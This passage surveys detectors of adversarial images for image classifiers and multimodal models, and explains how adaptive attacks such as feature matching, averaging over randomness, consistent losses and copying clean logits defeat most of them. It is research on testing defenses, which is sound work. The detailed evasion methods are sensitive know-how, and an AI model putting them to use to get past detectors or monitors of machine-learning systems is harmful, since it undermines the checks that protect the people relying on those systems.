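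If the match were exact, every later layer would produce the same output for x′ as for the clean image x*. The classifier would then give both the same label, and any statistic computed from the chosen layer onward would have the same value for both. The attacker doesn't need a weight or a formula for the statistic. In practice the match is only approximate, but a statistic usually has to tolerate some variation among clean images.

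Feature matching also avoids two common signs of an attack. Tramèr and colleagues observe that projected gradient descent tends to produce abnormally confident predictions, while attacks that seek the smallest change leave the image abnormally close to the boundary between classes. Matching the logits of a real image gives the adversarial image ordinary confidence. Against one detector that rejects unusual class probabilities, they first tried to lower its statistic directly and failed. They then matched internal features, which succeeded every time on CIFAR-10.

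The method gives no guarantee about a statistic computed from the pixels or from a layer before the chosen one, because two images can differ there and still match from the chosen layer onward. It is also likely to work less well on adversarially trained classifiers, because it is hard to match their logits to those of another class with a small perturbation.

### Averaging over a defense's randomness

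Some defenses add random noise to the image or randomly switch off parts of the network. The gradient then changes every time the attacker computes it, and a step that helps against one random draw may do nothing against the next.

The standard way to attack a randomized defense is expectation over transformation, which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. The attacker tries to lower the average loss over all draws of the defense's randomness. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so at each step the attacker takes several draws, computes a gradient for each and uses their mean to update the input. With 40 independent draws, the random error in the gradient is about six times smaller than with one.

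Tramèr and colleagues tested the effect of averaging on ME-Net, a defense that deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. Without averaging, their attack left the classifier with 35% accuracy. Averaging over 40 random deletions at every step reduced that to 15%. The averaging has to happen during the search, because combining finished images from several failed attacks is unlikely to produce one that works. Averaging also doesn't help if the attack optimizes the wrong loss. For example, an attack that makes a wrong label stable under noise can still produce a suspiciously confident prediction.

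A related problem arises when part of a defense, such as rounding, has no useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues run the real defense to compute its output, but use a smooth approximation of that part to compute the gradient. For a step that barely changes the image, such as mild noise removal, the approximation can return the image unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues caution that this works only for operations that are already almost smooth.

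### Whether the loss measures success

All these attacks optimize a loss, so their results depend on whether a better value means a stronger attack. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if it always does. With an inconsistent loss, even a perfect search can fail to find a successful adversarial example when one exists. The weighted sum in the example above is inconsistent. With λ = 1, the image in the last row has the lowest possible loss, but the classifier still labels it correctly, even though other images within the budget would have fooled both the classifier and the detector.

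In a less obvious case, a defense has a separate detector for each class. The classifier first chooses a label, and the detector for that label then accepts or rejects the image. The defense's designers wrote an attack that first fooled the classifier and then raised the highest score among the detectors for the wrong classes. Suppose the classifier now labels a picture of a dog as a cat. Detectors accept scores above 0, and the cat detector gives −1 while the truck detector gives 2. Raising the truck score from 2 to 5 improves the attack's loss, but the system uses only the cat detector, which still rejects the image.

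Tramèr and colleagues corrected the loss by choosing a target class in advance. The attack makes the classifier favor that class by a small margin, then raises only that class's detector score. They repeated this for each wrong class and kept the best result, which cut the system's robust accuracy from 30% to 11% at a 5% false-positive rate. The original attack had been carefully designed, and Tramèr and colleagues had at first expected the defense to hold.

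An attack with an inconsistent loss can fail even against a system with no real resistance, so its failure is not evidence that the detector works. A success is still valid evidence against the detector, because anyone can check that the classifier mislabels the resulting image and the detector accepts it. Tramèr and colleagues knowingly used an inconsistent loss against a defense in which three networks vote on the label. They attacked the average of the three networks' probabilities, although only two networks are needed to win the vote, and still reduced accuracy to 1.5%.

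An attack needs a loss that measures success and that gradient descent can minimize. A consistent loss can still be hard to optimize. The extra-class function, for example, gives a negative gap exactly when an attack succeeds, but it failed against the detector built on probabilities because its scale misdirected the search.

### Recurring themes in successful attacks

Tramèr and colleagues studied thirteen defenses from leading machine-learning conferences, some of them detectors. Almost all the original papers had included adaptive attacks, but stronger ones circumvented every defense. The new attacks used known techniques and were usually simpler than those in the original papers. Simplicity was the overall theme, because it is easier to find out why a simple attack fails. They also identified six more specific themes:

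- Attack the whole defense, or a function close to it. One defense compressed each image before classifying it. Including the compression in the gradient calculation was enough to make an existing attack work about as well as on an undefended network.
- Find the parts that matter. One complicated classifier added up four terms to score each class, but only one of them differed much between classes, so the attack could ignore the other three.
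- Choose an objective that makes the attack easier. Aiming at each wrong class in turn often works better than an untargeted attack, and feature matching can replace a complicated detector term.
- Make sure that the loss is consistent.
- Try different ways of optimizing it. Against a group of networks trained to disagree with one another, tripling the step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%, and using 250 steps reduced it to 10%.
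- Use a strong attack when combining a defense with adversarial training. A version of ME-Net trained in this way kept 32% accuracy under attack, while adversarial training alone gave the same kind of network more than 40%.

The themes in "On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" are not meant as a recipe, and no single attack strategy would have worked on all thirteen defenses it examines. The paper also urges researchers not to copy earlier attacks as templates, because someone can build a defense that stops any given attack but is still easy to break in another way.

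## Statistics of distance, density and principal components

Many detectors flag an input if it lies too far from clean examples. Some measure the distance in the pixels and others in a hidden layer of the classifier. Depending on the detector, an input may count as far if it deviates in a direction in which clean images hardly vary, has few clean examples nearby, or has an unusual pattern of distances to its neighbours.

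### Principal components

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a set of images varies most. The first component is the direction of greatest variance. Each later component has the greatest remaining variance at right angles to all earlier ones. An MNIST image has 784 pixels and therefore 784 components. If vⱼ is the j-th direction and x̄ is the average training image, an image's value on that component is

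cⱼ(x) = vⱼ · (x − x̄)

In 2017 Hendrycks and Gimpel reported that adversarial images have unusually large values on the late principal components. Carlini and Wagner found the same difference on MNIST and traced it to pixels near the border. MNIST's creators centred each digit in a larger frame, so these pixels are almost always exactly zero. The last 74 components consist mostly of these pixels and account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training set. An ordinary attack changes pixels everywhere, and even a faint change at the border produces unusually large values on these components.

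The signal therefore came from how MNIST was constructed. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean and adversarial images. The detector also failed on MNIST once they restricted the attack to the first k principal components.

Li and Li applied the same analysis to the network's hidden layers, using a chain of simple classifiers that accepts an image only if every classifier does. Against an early attack on ImageNet, the first classifier caught 80% of adversarial images with no false alarms. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack, which was not designed to evade the detector, the first classifier caught 62% on MNIST while flagging 37% of clean images, and 56% on CIFAR-10 while flagging 40%. False alarms accumulate along the chain, so five independent classifiers that each flagged 40% of clean images would together flag 92%. The full chain flagged 92% of clean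 images on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10.

### A "general metric" from singular values

Principal components describe a whole collection of images, but a related method needs only the pixels of one image. Kumar (2018), in *A general metric for identifying adversarial images*, treats each colour channel as a matrix and computes its singular values. These are the strengths of the simple row-and-column patterns that add up to the image. The first few are large and carry most of the visible content. A small perturbation barely affects them in relative terms, but it can greatly change the small ones. The statistic is the sum of the squared small singular values:

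ρ(x) = sₘ² + sₘ₊₁² + … + s_P²

The test has three steps:

1. Choose m so that in 95% of clean training images the m-th singular value is at most 1% of the largest.
2. Compute ρ for every training image and note the 5th and 95th percentiles.
3. Flag a new image if its ρ falls outside that range.

By construction, the test flags about 10% of clean images. With perturbations from 0.01 to 0.3, it caught every adversarial image on MNIST and 78% to 90% of them on CIFAR-10, without any adjustment for the attack. It missed attacks with a perturbation of 0.0001, but that is far less than one step in an 8-bit image file.

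The MNIST result probably depends on the same blank borders. A matrix with blank rows and columns has some singular values of exactly zero, and Kumar's lower and upper limits for ρ were about 10⁻¹⁵ and 0.0027. If all 784 pixels move by 0.01, the squared changes sum to 0.078, which is 29 times the upper limit, so the test works even if only a small part of the change affects the small singular values. On CIFAR-10 the detection rate fell as the perturbation grew, although a larger change should be easier to detect.

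The description "general" is based on tests of three attacks: the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent and a variant with momentum. All three tend to change nearly every pixel, and none took ρ into account. An attacker who did could build the perturbation from only the image's leading row-and-column patterns. This would leave the small singular values unchanged, as long as the leading ones remained larger. Kumar did not test whether such a perturbation can fool the classifier, but the successful attack on leading principal components makes it plausible.

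### Maximum mean discrepancy

The batch test that Grosse and colleagues used compares two sets of inputs, one known to be clean and one suspect. It relies on a kernel k(a, b), which measures how similar two inputs are. Their Gaussian kernel is close to 1 for nearly identical images and close to 0 for very different ones. With x₁ and x₂ drawn from the clean distribution and y₁ and y₂ from the suspect one, the squared discrepancy is

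MMD² = E k(x₁, x₂) + E k(y₁, y₂) − 2 E k(x₁, y₁)

where E denotes an average. If the distributions are the same, images are as similar across the two sets as within them, and the result is zero. With finite samples it is never exactly zero, so a permutation test determines how large a value chance alone would produce:

1. Compute the statistic for the clean set and the suspect set.
2. Pool the images, shuffle them, divide them into two new sets of the original sizes, and compute the statistic again.
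3. Repeat the shuffling many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a statistic at least as large as the observed one.

If 12 of 1,000 shuffles reach the observed value, the p-value is 0.012. This is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so we would conclude that the two sets come from different distributions.

Grosse and colleagues counted an attack as reliably detected at a given set size only if the test rejected all 200 random sets of that size. About 50 images were usually enough. Detection took as few as 10 images for an attack on a linear classifier, and as many as 100 for an attack that changed about 20 pixels per image on an MNIST network. An attack that changed about one pixel per MNIST digit on decision trees escaped detection even in sets of 500.

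Their measurements also show that the statistic responds to changes that are not attacks, such as blurring. The discrepancy between unaltered MNIST sets was 0.105. The fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.275 raised it to 0.603, and the 20-pixel attack raised it only to 0.140. Blurring the images raised it to 1.021.

Carlini and Wagner repeated the test with their own attack, which makes much smaller changes. The test detected no significant difference with 100 MNIST images or with all 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set. They had not designed the attack to evade the test. Grosse and colleagues acknowledged in a later version of their paper that optimization-based attacks defeat their approach, though such attacks need more computation.

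A test that finds no difference between two distributions does not show that they are the same. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reproduced the failure on CIFAR-10 and gave two reasons for it. A Gaussian kernel on raw pixels is a poor measure of how similar two photographs are, and nobody had tuned its width to make the test sensitive. The paper also found that the permutation test, which assumes independent images, raises too many false alarms when an attacker makes several versions of one picture. This flaw makes the test's results unreliable but does not explain the missed attacks.

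Their replacement kernel is

k(x, y) = [ (1 − ε₀) κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + ε₀ ] · q(x, y)

Here φ gives the outputs of a late layer of the classifier, κ and q are Gaussian kernels on those outputs and on the pixels, and ε₀ is a small constant, unrelated to the perturbation budget. The procedure tunes ε₀ and the two kernel widths on part of the suspect set, by maximizing the estimated discrepancy divided by its standard deviation. It then runs the test on the rest, using a resampling method that allows for dependence between images. On sets of 500 CIFAR-10 images, this test detected six kinds of attack at a budget of 8/255 more often than the alternatives did.

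The clean and attacked sets in these experiments did differ, and the earlier test had missed it. It is less clear how well the new test would work against an informed attacker. Gao and colleagues attacked a version with fixed settings, arguing that an attacker cannot anticipate the tuned ones. One attack aimed only to lower the test statistic, and 89% of its images fooled the classifier. Another also aimed to raise the classifier's loss, yet only 61% of its images fooled the classifier. Adding that aim should have increased misclassification, so the second attack's two objectives were probably badly balanced. The test detected both attacks. Neither attack matched the late-layer outputs of clean images, which would remove much of the difference that the new kernel measures.

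### Kernel density in the last hidden layer

A density score, unlike a batch test, can judge a single image. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) proposed one in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*. They assumed that clean images of each class lie close to a smooth, low-dimensional surface and that an attack pushes an image off it. If the classifier assigns label t to x, their score measures how close x lies to the training images with that label:

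K(x) = (1/|Xₜ|) Σ exp( −‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ² )

The sum runs over the set Xₜ of training images labelled t, φ gives the outputs of the last hidden layer, and σ sets how quickly a training image's weight falls with distance. The detector flags images with a low score. The minus sign gives nearby training images the most weight. Carlini and Wagner omit it when they restate the formula, which would make the score grow with distance.

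Feinman and colleagues expected the score to fail for images that end up close to the wrong class's surface, so they combined it with a measure of the network's uncertainty. This gave an AUC of 0.93 on MNIST and 0.86 on CIFAR-10. The AUC on CIFAR-10 ranged from 0.72 for the fast gradient sign method to 0.95 for an iterative attack that continued well past the first wrong label, even though neither attack was designed to evade the detector.

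The two papers disagree about the direction of the effect on CIFAR-10. Feinman and colleagues found that 92.4% of images from a Carlini-Wagner attack had a lower density than their originals, but in the re-test described earlier, 80% had a higher density. The two teams used different networks and different versions of the attack. Feinman and colleagues used a version that limits the number of altered pixels but can change each one drastically, and its average L2 distortion was 2.70. Carlini and Wagner used the version that minimizes L2 distortion. In another of their experiments, that version needed an average L2 distortion of only 0.169 against an undefended CIFAR-10 network.

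A higher density is not so surprising, because the score depends on the class that the attack moves the image toward. When Feinman and colleagues followed a few MNIST digits through an attack, the density under the true class fell while the density under the wrong class rose.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Two points can have equally dense surroundings that are arranged differently. If data fill a d-dimensional space evenly, doubling the radius around a point multiplies the number of neighbours by 2ᵈ, so the growth in neighbours gives an estimate of d. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, estimate it from the distances r₁, …, rₖ to the k nearest clean examples:

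LID(x) = −[ (1/k) Σ log(rᵢ / rₖ) ]⁻¹

The estimate is 1.7 for four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, and 12.5 for four neighbours at distances 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4. A high value means that the nearest neighbours are all about equally far away.

Ma and colleagues expected the estimate to be higher for adversarial images because clean images lie near a surface with few dimensions, while an attacker can change every pixel and so move an image in any direction. The altered image's neighbours then tend to come from several classes. They computed the estimate at every layer of a network, using 20 neighbours from random batches of 100 images, and trained a simple classifier on the results. Across five attacks and three datasets, the classifier generally outperformed earlier detection measures, including kernel density. They presented the method as a way to study adversarial images, not as a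 defense, and left tests at different levels of attack confidence to later work.

Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) ran those tests in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*. Besides the Carlini-Wagner attack they used EAD, an extension of it that also penalizes the sum of the absolute changes. Neither attack took the detector into account. The table gives the share of attacks detected on CIFAR-10 as the attack's confidence setting κ rises:

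| κ | Carlini-Wagner, detector trained at the same κ | EAD, detector trained at the same κ | Carlini-Wagner, detector trained on all five settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 43% | 45% |
| 10 | 65% | 60% | 43% |
| 20 | 43% | 47% | 43% |
| 30 | 43% | 44% | 44% |
| 40 | 40% | 41% | 42% |

The detector worked well only against the Carlini-Wagner attack at its lowest confidence. Training it on a wider range of examples did not fix this, and it then failed against that attack too. Attacks built on a different network also evaded it. On MNIST, it caught 31% of the images made with EAD at κ = 40, while about 68% went undetected and were misclassified.

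Athalye and colleagues had already found that high-confidence images fool this detector. The statistic is hard to attack directly because its gradient depends on which examples are the nearest neighbours, but they didn't need that gradient, since raising the confidence was enough. *GradID* (2025) applies the idea to a different space. It estimates the intrinsic dimension of the loss gradients with respect to the network's weights, on the hypothesis that clean and adversarial inputs differ consistently there.

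### Mahalanobis distance and diffusion scores

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input lies from the average of the clean data, relative to how much clean data vary in that direction:

M(z) = √( (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) )

Here z is usually a vector of hidden-layer outputs, μ is the clean average and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. If clean data have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a shift of 1 from the average gives a distance of 0.5 in the first direction and 10 in the second. M² is the sum of the squared principal components, each divided by its variance, so the distance gives the most weight to the late components that Hendrycks and Gimpel examined. In 2018, Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed using this distance to detect both adversarial and unfamiliar inputs, with a separate average for each class.

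That sensitivity can also cause false alarms. Gao and colleagues tried their batch test with features based on Mahalanobis distance and on local intrinsic dimensionality. Both versions flagged clean batches far more often than the intended 5%, so the team dropped them from the remaining comparisons. Mahalanobis distance is also a smooth function of the network's outputs, so an attacker can add it to the loss without the difficulty that nearest neighbours cause.

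Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, provide another density score. They learn to estimate ∇ₓ log p(x), a vector pointing in the direction in which a (usually noisy) image would most quickly become more probable. A detector can flag images for which this vector is unusually long. If clean data followed a normal distribution, the vector would be −Σ⁻¹(x − μ), and its squared length would be the sum of the squared principal components of x − μ, each divided by the square of its variance. It would therefore give even more weight to directions with low variance than the Mahalanobis distance does. Because a separate network computes the vector from the pixels, an attacker who only matched the classifier's hidden features to those of clean images would not control its length. An attacker with full access can still include the length in the loss, but must then compute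 gradients through a second large network.

### Geometric scores in models of images and text

*GeoDetect* applies four of these scores to models that represent images and text in a shared space: the average distance to the k nearest clean examples (k-NN), local intrinsic dimensionality, kernel density and Mahalanobis distance. To explain why they should work, it proves that an adversarial image lies farther on average from a random clean image than its original does. The proof assumes that the attack maximizes divergence from the clean distribution, and that adversarial representations end up more than three times as far from the clean surface as clean ones can be. An attacker trying to evade the detector would instead try to keep adversarial representations close to clean ones.

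The results were often nearly perfect against attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. With one version of the CLIP model, all four scores had an AUC of 1.00 on CIFAR-10. One exception involved ALBEF, a model that merges image and text in a later stage. When k-NN was applied to the image representation but the attack targeted the merged one, the AUC of k-NN on ImageNet was 0.52, compared with 0.99 when the attack targeted the image representation.

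For its adaptive tests, *GeoDetect* subtracted 0.1 times the detection score from the attack's objective. The attacker computed the score from a different batch of clean examples than the detector used. These are the AUCs for attacks on the image representation in Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs:

| Model | k-NN, oblivious | k-NN, adaptive | LID, oblivious | LID, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
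| CLIP (ResNet-50) | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| ALBEF | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| TCL | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.77 |

An AUC of 0.51 is no better than guessing, although the paper describes the detector as robust. An AUC of 0.32 means the detector tended to score adversarial images as more normal than clean ones. AUCs were higher on COCO, a second collection, ranging from 0.68 to 0.74 for k-NN and from 0.84 to 0.95 for LID.

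Some of the higher figures probably reflect a weak attack. When the attacker targeted ALBEF's merged representation on Flickr30k, the AUC of LID rose from 0.74 for the ordinary attack to 0.90 for the adaptive one. An informed attacker can always use the ordinary attack instead, so an adaptive attack that is easier to detect has failed to find the best option available. It may have failed because it used only one weight, 0.1, and the range of weights that work can be narrow.

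### What evasion cost the attacker

These statistics all measure side effects of an attack. Many attacks disturb blank borders or leave an image unusually far from its neighbours, but a classifier can mislabel an image that shows neither effect. In several cases the attacker didn't have to know about the detector, because a smaller change or a higher confidence setting removed the side effect.

The kernel density detector made evasion clearly harder on MNIST. To fool both the classifier and the detector, Carlini and Wagner had to raise the average distortion by 86%, from 2.05 to 3.81, at which point people begin to notice the changes. They attribute this to the detector's similarity to a nearest-neighbour classifier. An altered digit passes only if its hidden features lie close to those of real digits from the class it is mistaken for, which on MNIST takes a visible change. On CIFAR-10, changes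 nobody can see are enough. Keeping the detector secret did not help on MNIST, since an attacker who built a substitute detector from a separate 5% of the training data succeeded at the same distortion.

Any increase in the distortion an attacker needs also has to be measured against a sensible baseline. Bhagoji and colleagues proposed keeping only the first principal components of each image, so that an attacker could not use the late ones. With 25 components, fooling the MNIST classifier took nearly three times as much distortion as with all 784. But the method required a simple type of network that was already easy to fool. Carlini and Wagner found that almost any undefended convolutional network was both more accurate and harder to fool than the simple network with the defense. Using the reduced images with a convolutional network did not make it harder to fool.

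The choice of measure can even reverse the result. In *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection*, Bao, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten sevens from nines using fewer and fewer pixels. Fooling the classifier that used every pixel took three times as much total absolute change to the image as fooling one that used 10. After adjusting for the number of pixels, Bao and colleagues ranked the 10-pixel classifier as more secure. They also found that the mean discrepancy between adversarial and clean images grew as they removed pixels, and concluded that attacks became easier to detect. But the discrepancy between two sets of clean images grew at about the same rate, so the attacks were no easier to distinguish from ordinary variation.

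## Statistics of how a prediction responds to noise

Distance and density scores compare an input with stored clean examples. Another family of detectors needs little more than the classifier. These detectors randomly perturb the input or the network, run the classifier again, and flag the input if the prediction changes too much.

These detectors are based on the hypothesis that adversarial images lie closer than clean images to the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier switches from one label to another. They should lie closer because an attacker who wants a small change stops soon after crossing the boundary. If so, random noise should change the label of an adversarial image more often than that of a clean one.

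### Distance from the boundary

The hypothesis is easiest to check for a flat boundary. Suppose an input lies at distance d from it, and the noise adds an independent normal number with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. The label then changes with probability Φ(−d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a total length of about 5.5, but only the part at right angles to the boundary matters:

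| Input | Distance from the boundary | Share of noisy copies with a different label |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0.50 | Almost none |
| Attack that stops just past the boundary | 0.02 | 42% |
| Attack that continues past the boundary | 0.30 | 0.1% |

The second attack needs 54% more distortion than the first (0.80 instead of 0.52), and the noise then hardly ever changes the predicted label. So even in this simple case, the statistic detects attacks that stop early, and an attacker can evade it by adding more distortion.

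Real boundaries are curved, and measurements on real networks contradict the literal form of the hypothesis. *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) found that clean CIFAR-10 images were slightly closer to the nearest boundary than adversarial ones, with average L2 distances of 0.27 and 0.37 respectively.

Adding noise can still help distinguish adversarial images from clean ones. Noise rarely moves an image toward the nearest boundary, so its effect on the prediction depends on how much of the surrounding space has a different label. A clean image has a boundary close by in a few directions, which an attacker finds by following the gradient and random noise almost never hits. An adversarial image tends to sit in a narrow cone of the wrong class, surrounded by the true class. Roth and colleagues also found that an adversarial image was typically about thirteen times closer to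 its original than to any other image in the dataset, so they expected noise to shift the prediction toward the original class in particular.

### Dropout uncertainty

Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of a network during training, so that the network doesn't come to rely on any one of them. Normally all units are on again after training, but Feinman and colleagues left dropout on and ran each image through the network many times. They used the spread of the predictions to measure the network's uncertainty, relying on a theoretical result that a network trained with dropout approximates a Bayesian model. They then combined this measure with their density score.

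If Fₜ(x) is the vector of class probabilities on the t-th of T runs, the statistic is

U(x) = (1/T) Σ ‖Fₜ(x)‖² − ‖(1/T) Σ Fₜ(x)‖²

The statistic is the variance of each class's predicted probability across runs, summed over all classes. It is zero if every run gives the same answer. If 15 of 30 runs are certain of one class and the other 15 are certain of another, it is 0.5. If 29 are certain of one class and one is certain of another, it is 0.064. Carlini and Wagner used 30 runs and a threshold of 0.02 when they re-tested the method, so a single run that confidently disagreed was enough to flag an image.

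The original results already showed that an attack does not always raise uncertainty. On CIFAR-10, 92.9% of images from a Carlini-Wagner attack had higher uncertainty than their originals, as did 83.4% of images from an iterative attack that stopped at the first wrong label. When the iterative attack continued well past that point, the share was only 4.0%, because the network had become more certain of the wrong label than it had been of the right one. Feinman and colleagues' combined detector still caught this attack, probably because the density score fell in 98.8% of cases.

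In the re-test, dropout uncertainty worked well against attackers who did not try to evade it. On MNIST, it detected 96% of images from two weak attacks while flagging under 1% of clean ones. It detected 75% of Carlini-Wagner images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10, whereas most of the ten detectors did worse on CIFAR-10.

Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack treated "adversarial" as an extra class, and the detector still caught 60% of its images. The trouble was the scale of the loss, because U is built from probabilities. Their second attack left U out altogether. They drew K random dropout patterns, which gave K ordinary networks with fixed connections, and minimized

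ℓ′(x′) = ℓ₁(x′) + ℓ₂(x′) + … + ℓ_K(x′)

where ℓⱼ is the usual Carlini-Wagner loss on the j-th network. If all K networks give the target label and K is large, a freshly drawn network will very probably give it too, and the uncertainty is then low. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

The attack evaded the dropout detector, but it had to distort the images more. The average distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST, where the changes begin to be visible. On CIFAR-10 it rose about fivefold, to 1.1, and the changes were still invisible. Carlini and Wagner nevertheless called this the only one of the ten detectors that was not completely broken. The kernel density detector had forced slightly more distortion on MNIST (3.81) but was useless on CIFAR-10, whereas dropout increased the distortion needed on both.

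Carlini and Wagner explain that the randomness removes most of the benefit of knowing the defense. Even an attacker who has every parameter can't predict which units will be off, so the image has to fool many different networks. That is nearly the same task as fooling a network the attacker has never seen, which on CIFAR-10 takes about four times the distortion of an ordinary attack. Consistent with this, the images also fooled a separately trained MNIST network 90% of the time, and 98% of the time with 15% more distortion. Carlini and Wagner considered randomization the most promising direction for later work, particularly if someone could stop adversarial examples from transferring between networks. But it only increased the distortion an attack needed, and at the distortions they measured, the detector caught almost nothing.

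A fixed disturbance offers no such protection. One of the other nine detectors blurred each image by averaging every 3 × 3 block of pixels. Blurring undid 80% of low-confidence attacks on MNIST, and an attacker who didn't account for the blur needed three times the distortion to survive it. But blurring is equivalent to adding a layer at the front of the network. Once Carlini and Wagner included that layer in their attack, it needed no more distortion than it did without the defense.

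### The Odds are Odd

Adding noise to an adversarial image often leaves the predicted label unchanged, even when it lowers the classifier's confidence in that label. On CIFAR-10, Roth and colleagues found that noise raised the probability of the true class faster than that of any other class, but on average not enough to make it the most probable class. They therefore built a test on the logits, which can show a shift too small to change the label.

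Let y be the label the classifier gives to x, let i be any other class, and let δ be random noise. The statistic is the average change in the gap between the two logits:

Tᵢ(x) = E[ (Z(x+δ)ᵢ − Z(x+δ)_y) − (Z(x)ᵢ − Z(x)_y) ]

A large Tᵢ means that noise raises the logit of class i relative to that of the assigned label. The test standardizes each Tᵢ using clean images with the same pair of classes, and flags x if any Tᵢ exceeds its threshold. The class whose statistic exceeds its threshold by the most is also a guess at the true label. If the logits were linear functions of the pixels, Tᵢ would be zero for every input, because the effects of noise on each logit would average to zero. The test therefore depends entirely on how the logits curve near x.

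Against projected gradient descent with a budget of 8/255, the test caught 99.1% of attacks on a large CIFAR-10 network and flagged 0.2% of clean images. On five ImageNet networks, with a budget of 2/255, it caught at least 99.6%. Running the attack for 1,000 steps instead of 10 made almost no difference.

Roth and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the noise and averaged the loss over 100 noisy copies at each step. Detection on the large network fell to 71.4%, with 4.5% of clean images flagged. They considered this remarkably high, noting that dropout uncertainty had caught only 2% in a comparable test. But even with a second classifier that guessed the true label, the system was right on only 56.0% of images under the informed attack, compared with 92.7% under the ordinary one. An adversarially trained version of the same network, with no detector, scored 55.2% under projected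 gradient descent.

#### Sensitivity and excess confidence

Tramèr and colleagues worked out why these attacks failed by splitting the statistic in two:

Tᵢ(x) = s₁ + s₂, where s₁ = E[ Z(x+δ)ᵢ − Z(x+δ)_y ] and s₂ = Z(x)_y − Z(x)ᵢ

The second term, s₂, is the lead of the assigned label over class i on the image as received. It is large if the classifier is very confident. The first term, s₁, is the average lead of class i over the assigned label once noise is present. It is large if noise often changes the prediction. An image passes only if the sum is small. The following invented numbers show how different attacks would fare with a threshold of 3:

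| Image | s₁ (sensitivity to noise) | s₂ (confidence) | Sum | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | −9 | 10 | 1 | No |
| Smallest-change attack | 5 | 0.5 | 5.5 | Yes |
| Projected gradient descent | −20 | 40 | 20 | Yes |
| The same, averaged over noise | −34 | 40 | 6 | Yes |
| Attack that copies clean logits | −9 | 10 | 1 | No |

An attack that minimizes the change to the input, such as Carlini-Wagner at its lowest confidence, keeps s₂ tiny, but s₁ is high because noise easily undoes its effect. Projected gradient descent has the opposite problem. It keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, which makes s₂ abnormally large. Averaging over noise lowers s₁ but leaves s₂ too large, which explains why the informed attack in the original paper looked weak.

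An adversarial image need not be extreme in either respect. The classifier labels clean images of the target class with moderate confidence, and its predictions for them are stable under noise. Tramèr and colleagues therefore picked one of these images and altered the attacked image until its logits matched the clean image's. Matching the logits directly sets s₂. It doesn't control s₁, which depends on the logits of the noisy copies, but s₁ usually fell in the normal range too. The attack fooled the classifier every time, and the test detected 17% of the images.

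Roth and colleagues had also proposed a version with ten kinds of noise, which needs thousands of runs of the network per image. That version caught only 10% of adversarial images. Ten kinds of noise give ten chances to flag a clean image by mistake, so each threshold has to be more lenient. When Tramèr and colleagues also matched the logits on noisy copies, detection fell to 0%. The test flags some clean images, so it now flagged adversarial images less often than real photographs.

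Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, independently broke the test in much the same way, but their attack imitates averages instead of a single image. For each class, they computed the average logits of clean images and of noisy clean images, then altered the attacked image so that its logits approached both averages. The table gives the share of attacks that the test caught on CIFAR-10 at a 5% false-positive rate. Pixel values range from −1 to 1.

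| Standard deviation of the detector's noise | High-confidence Carlini-Wagner loss | The same, averaged over noisy copies | Copying clean logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 55.4% | 51.8% | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 48.8% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 98.4% | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 98.6% | 88.2% | 0.0% |

The last row supports the decomposition. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 pushes about 92% of the pixel values to one end of the range or the other. This leaves so little of the picture that the classifier's response to the noisy copies can hardly depend on what the original showed, and s₁ must be nearly the same for all images with a given label. The test still caught 98.6% of the ordinary attacks, so it was probably measuring almost nothing but excess confidence. An attacker gains little by making an attack robust to such noise, but can defeat the test completely by copying clean logits.

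Both teams attacked normally trained networks. Tramèr and colleagues left open how well the test would work on an adversarially trained network, where logits are harder to match.

### Two opposed criteria

If attackers evade a noise test by moving further from the boundary, a detector could also reject images that are too far from it. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, built a detector on this idea. They started from the same geometry that Roth and colleagues had measured: clean images resist random noise, yet a gradient attack reaches a wrong label from them in very few steps. An image has to pass two tests:

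1. **Resistance to noise.** The detector adds Gaussian noise δ and computes Δ = ‖F(x) − F(x+δ)‖₁, the total change in the class probabilities. It rejects the image if Δ is large.
2. **Closeness to a boundary.** The detector attacks the image itself and counts the gradient steps until the label changes, once toward a chosen class and once toward any other class. It rejects the image if either count is large.

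Yu and colleagues showed that the first test fails on its own. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet pictures with a loss that included Δ. To avoid excess confidence, they aimed for the clean image's probabilities with the true and target classes swapped. After about 100 attack steps, the adversarial images' values of Δ overlapped with those of clean images and then fell below them. At almost the same time, the step count in the second test began to rise. After 400 attack steps, the step counts for the middle 40% of adversarial images had almost no overlap with those for the middle 40% of clean images. An attacker seemed unable to satisfy one test without failing the other.

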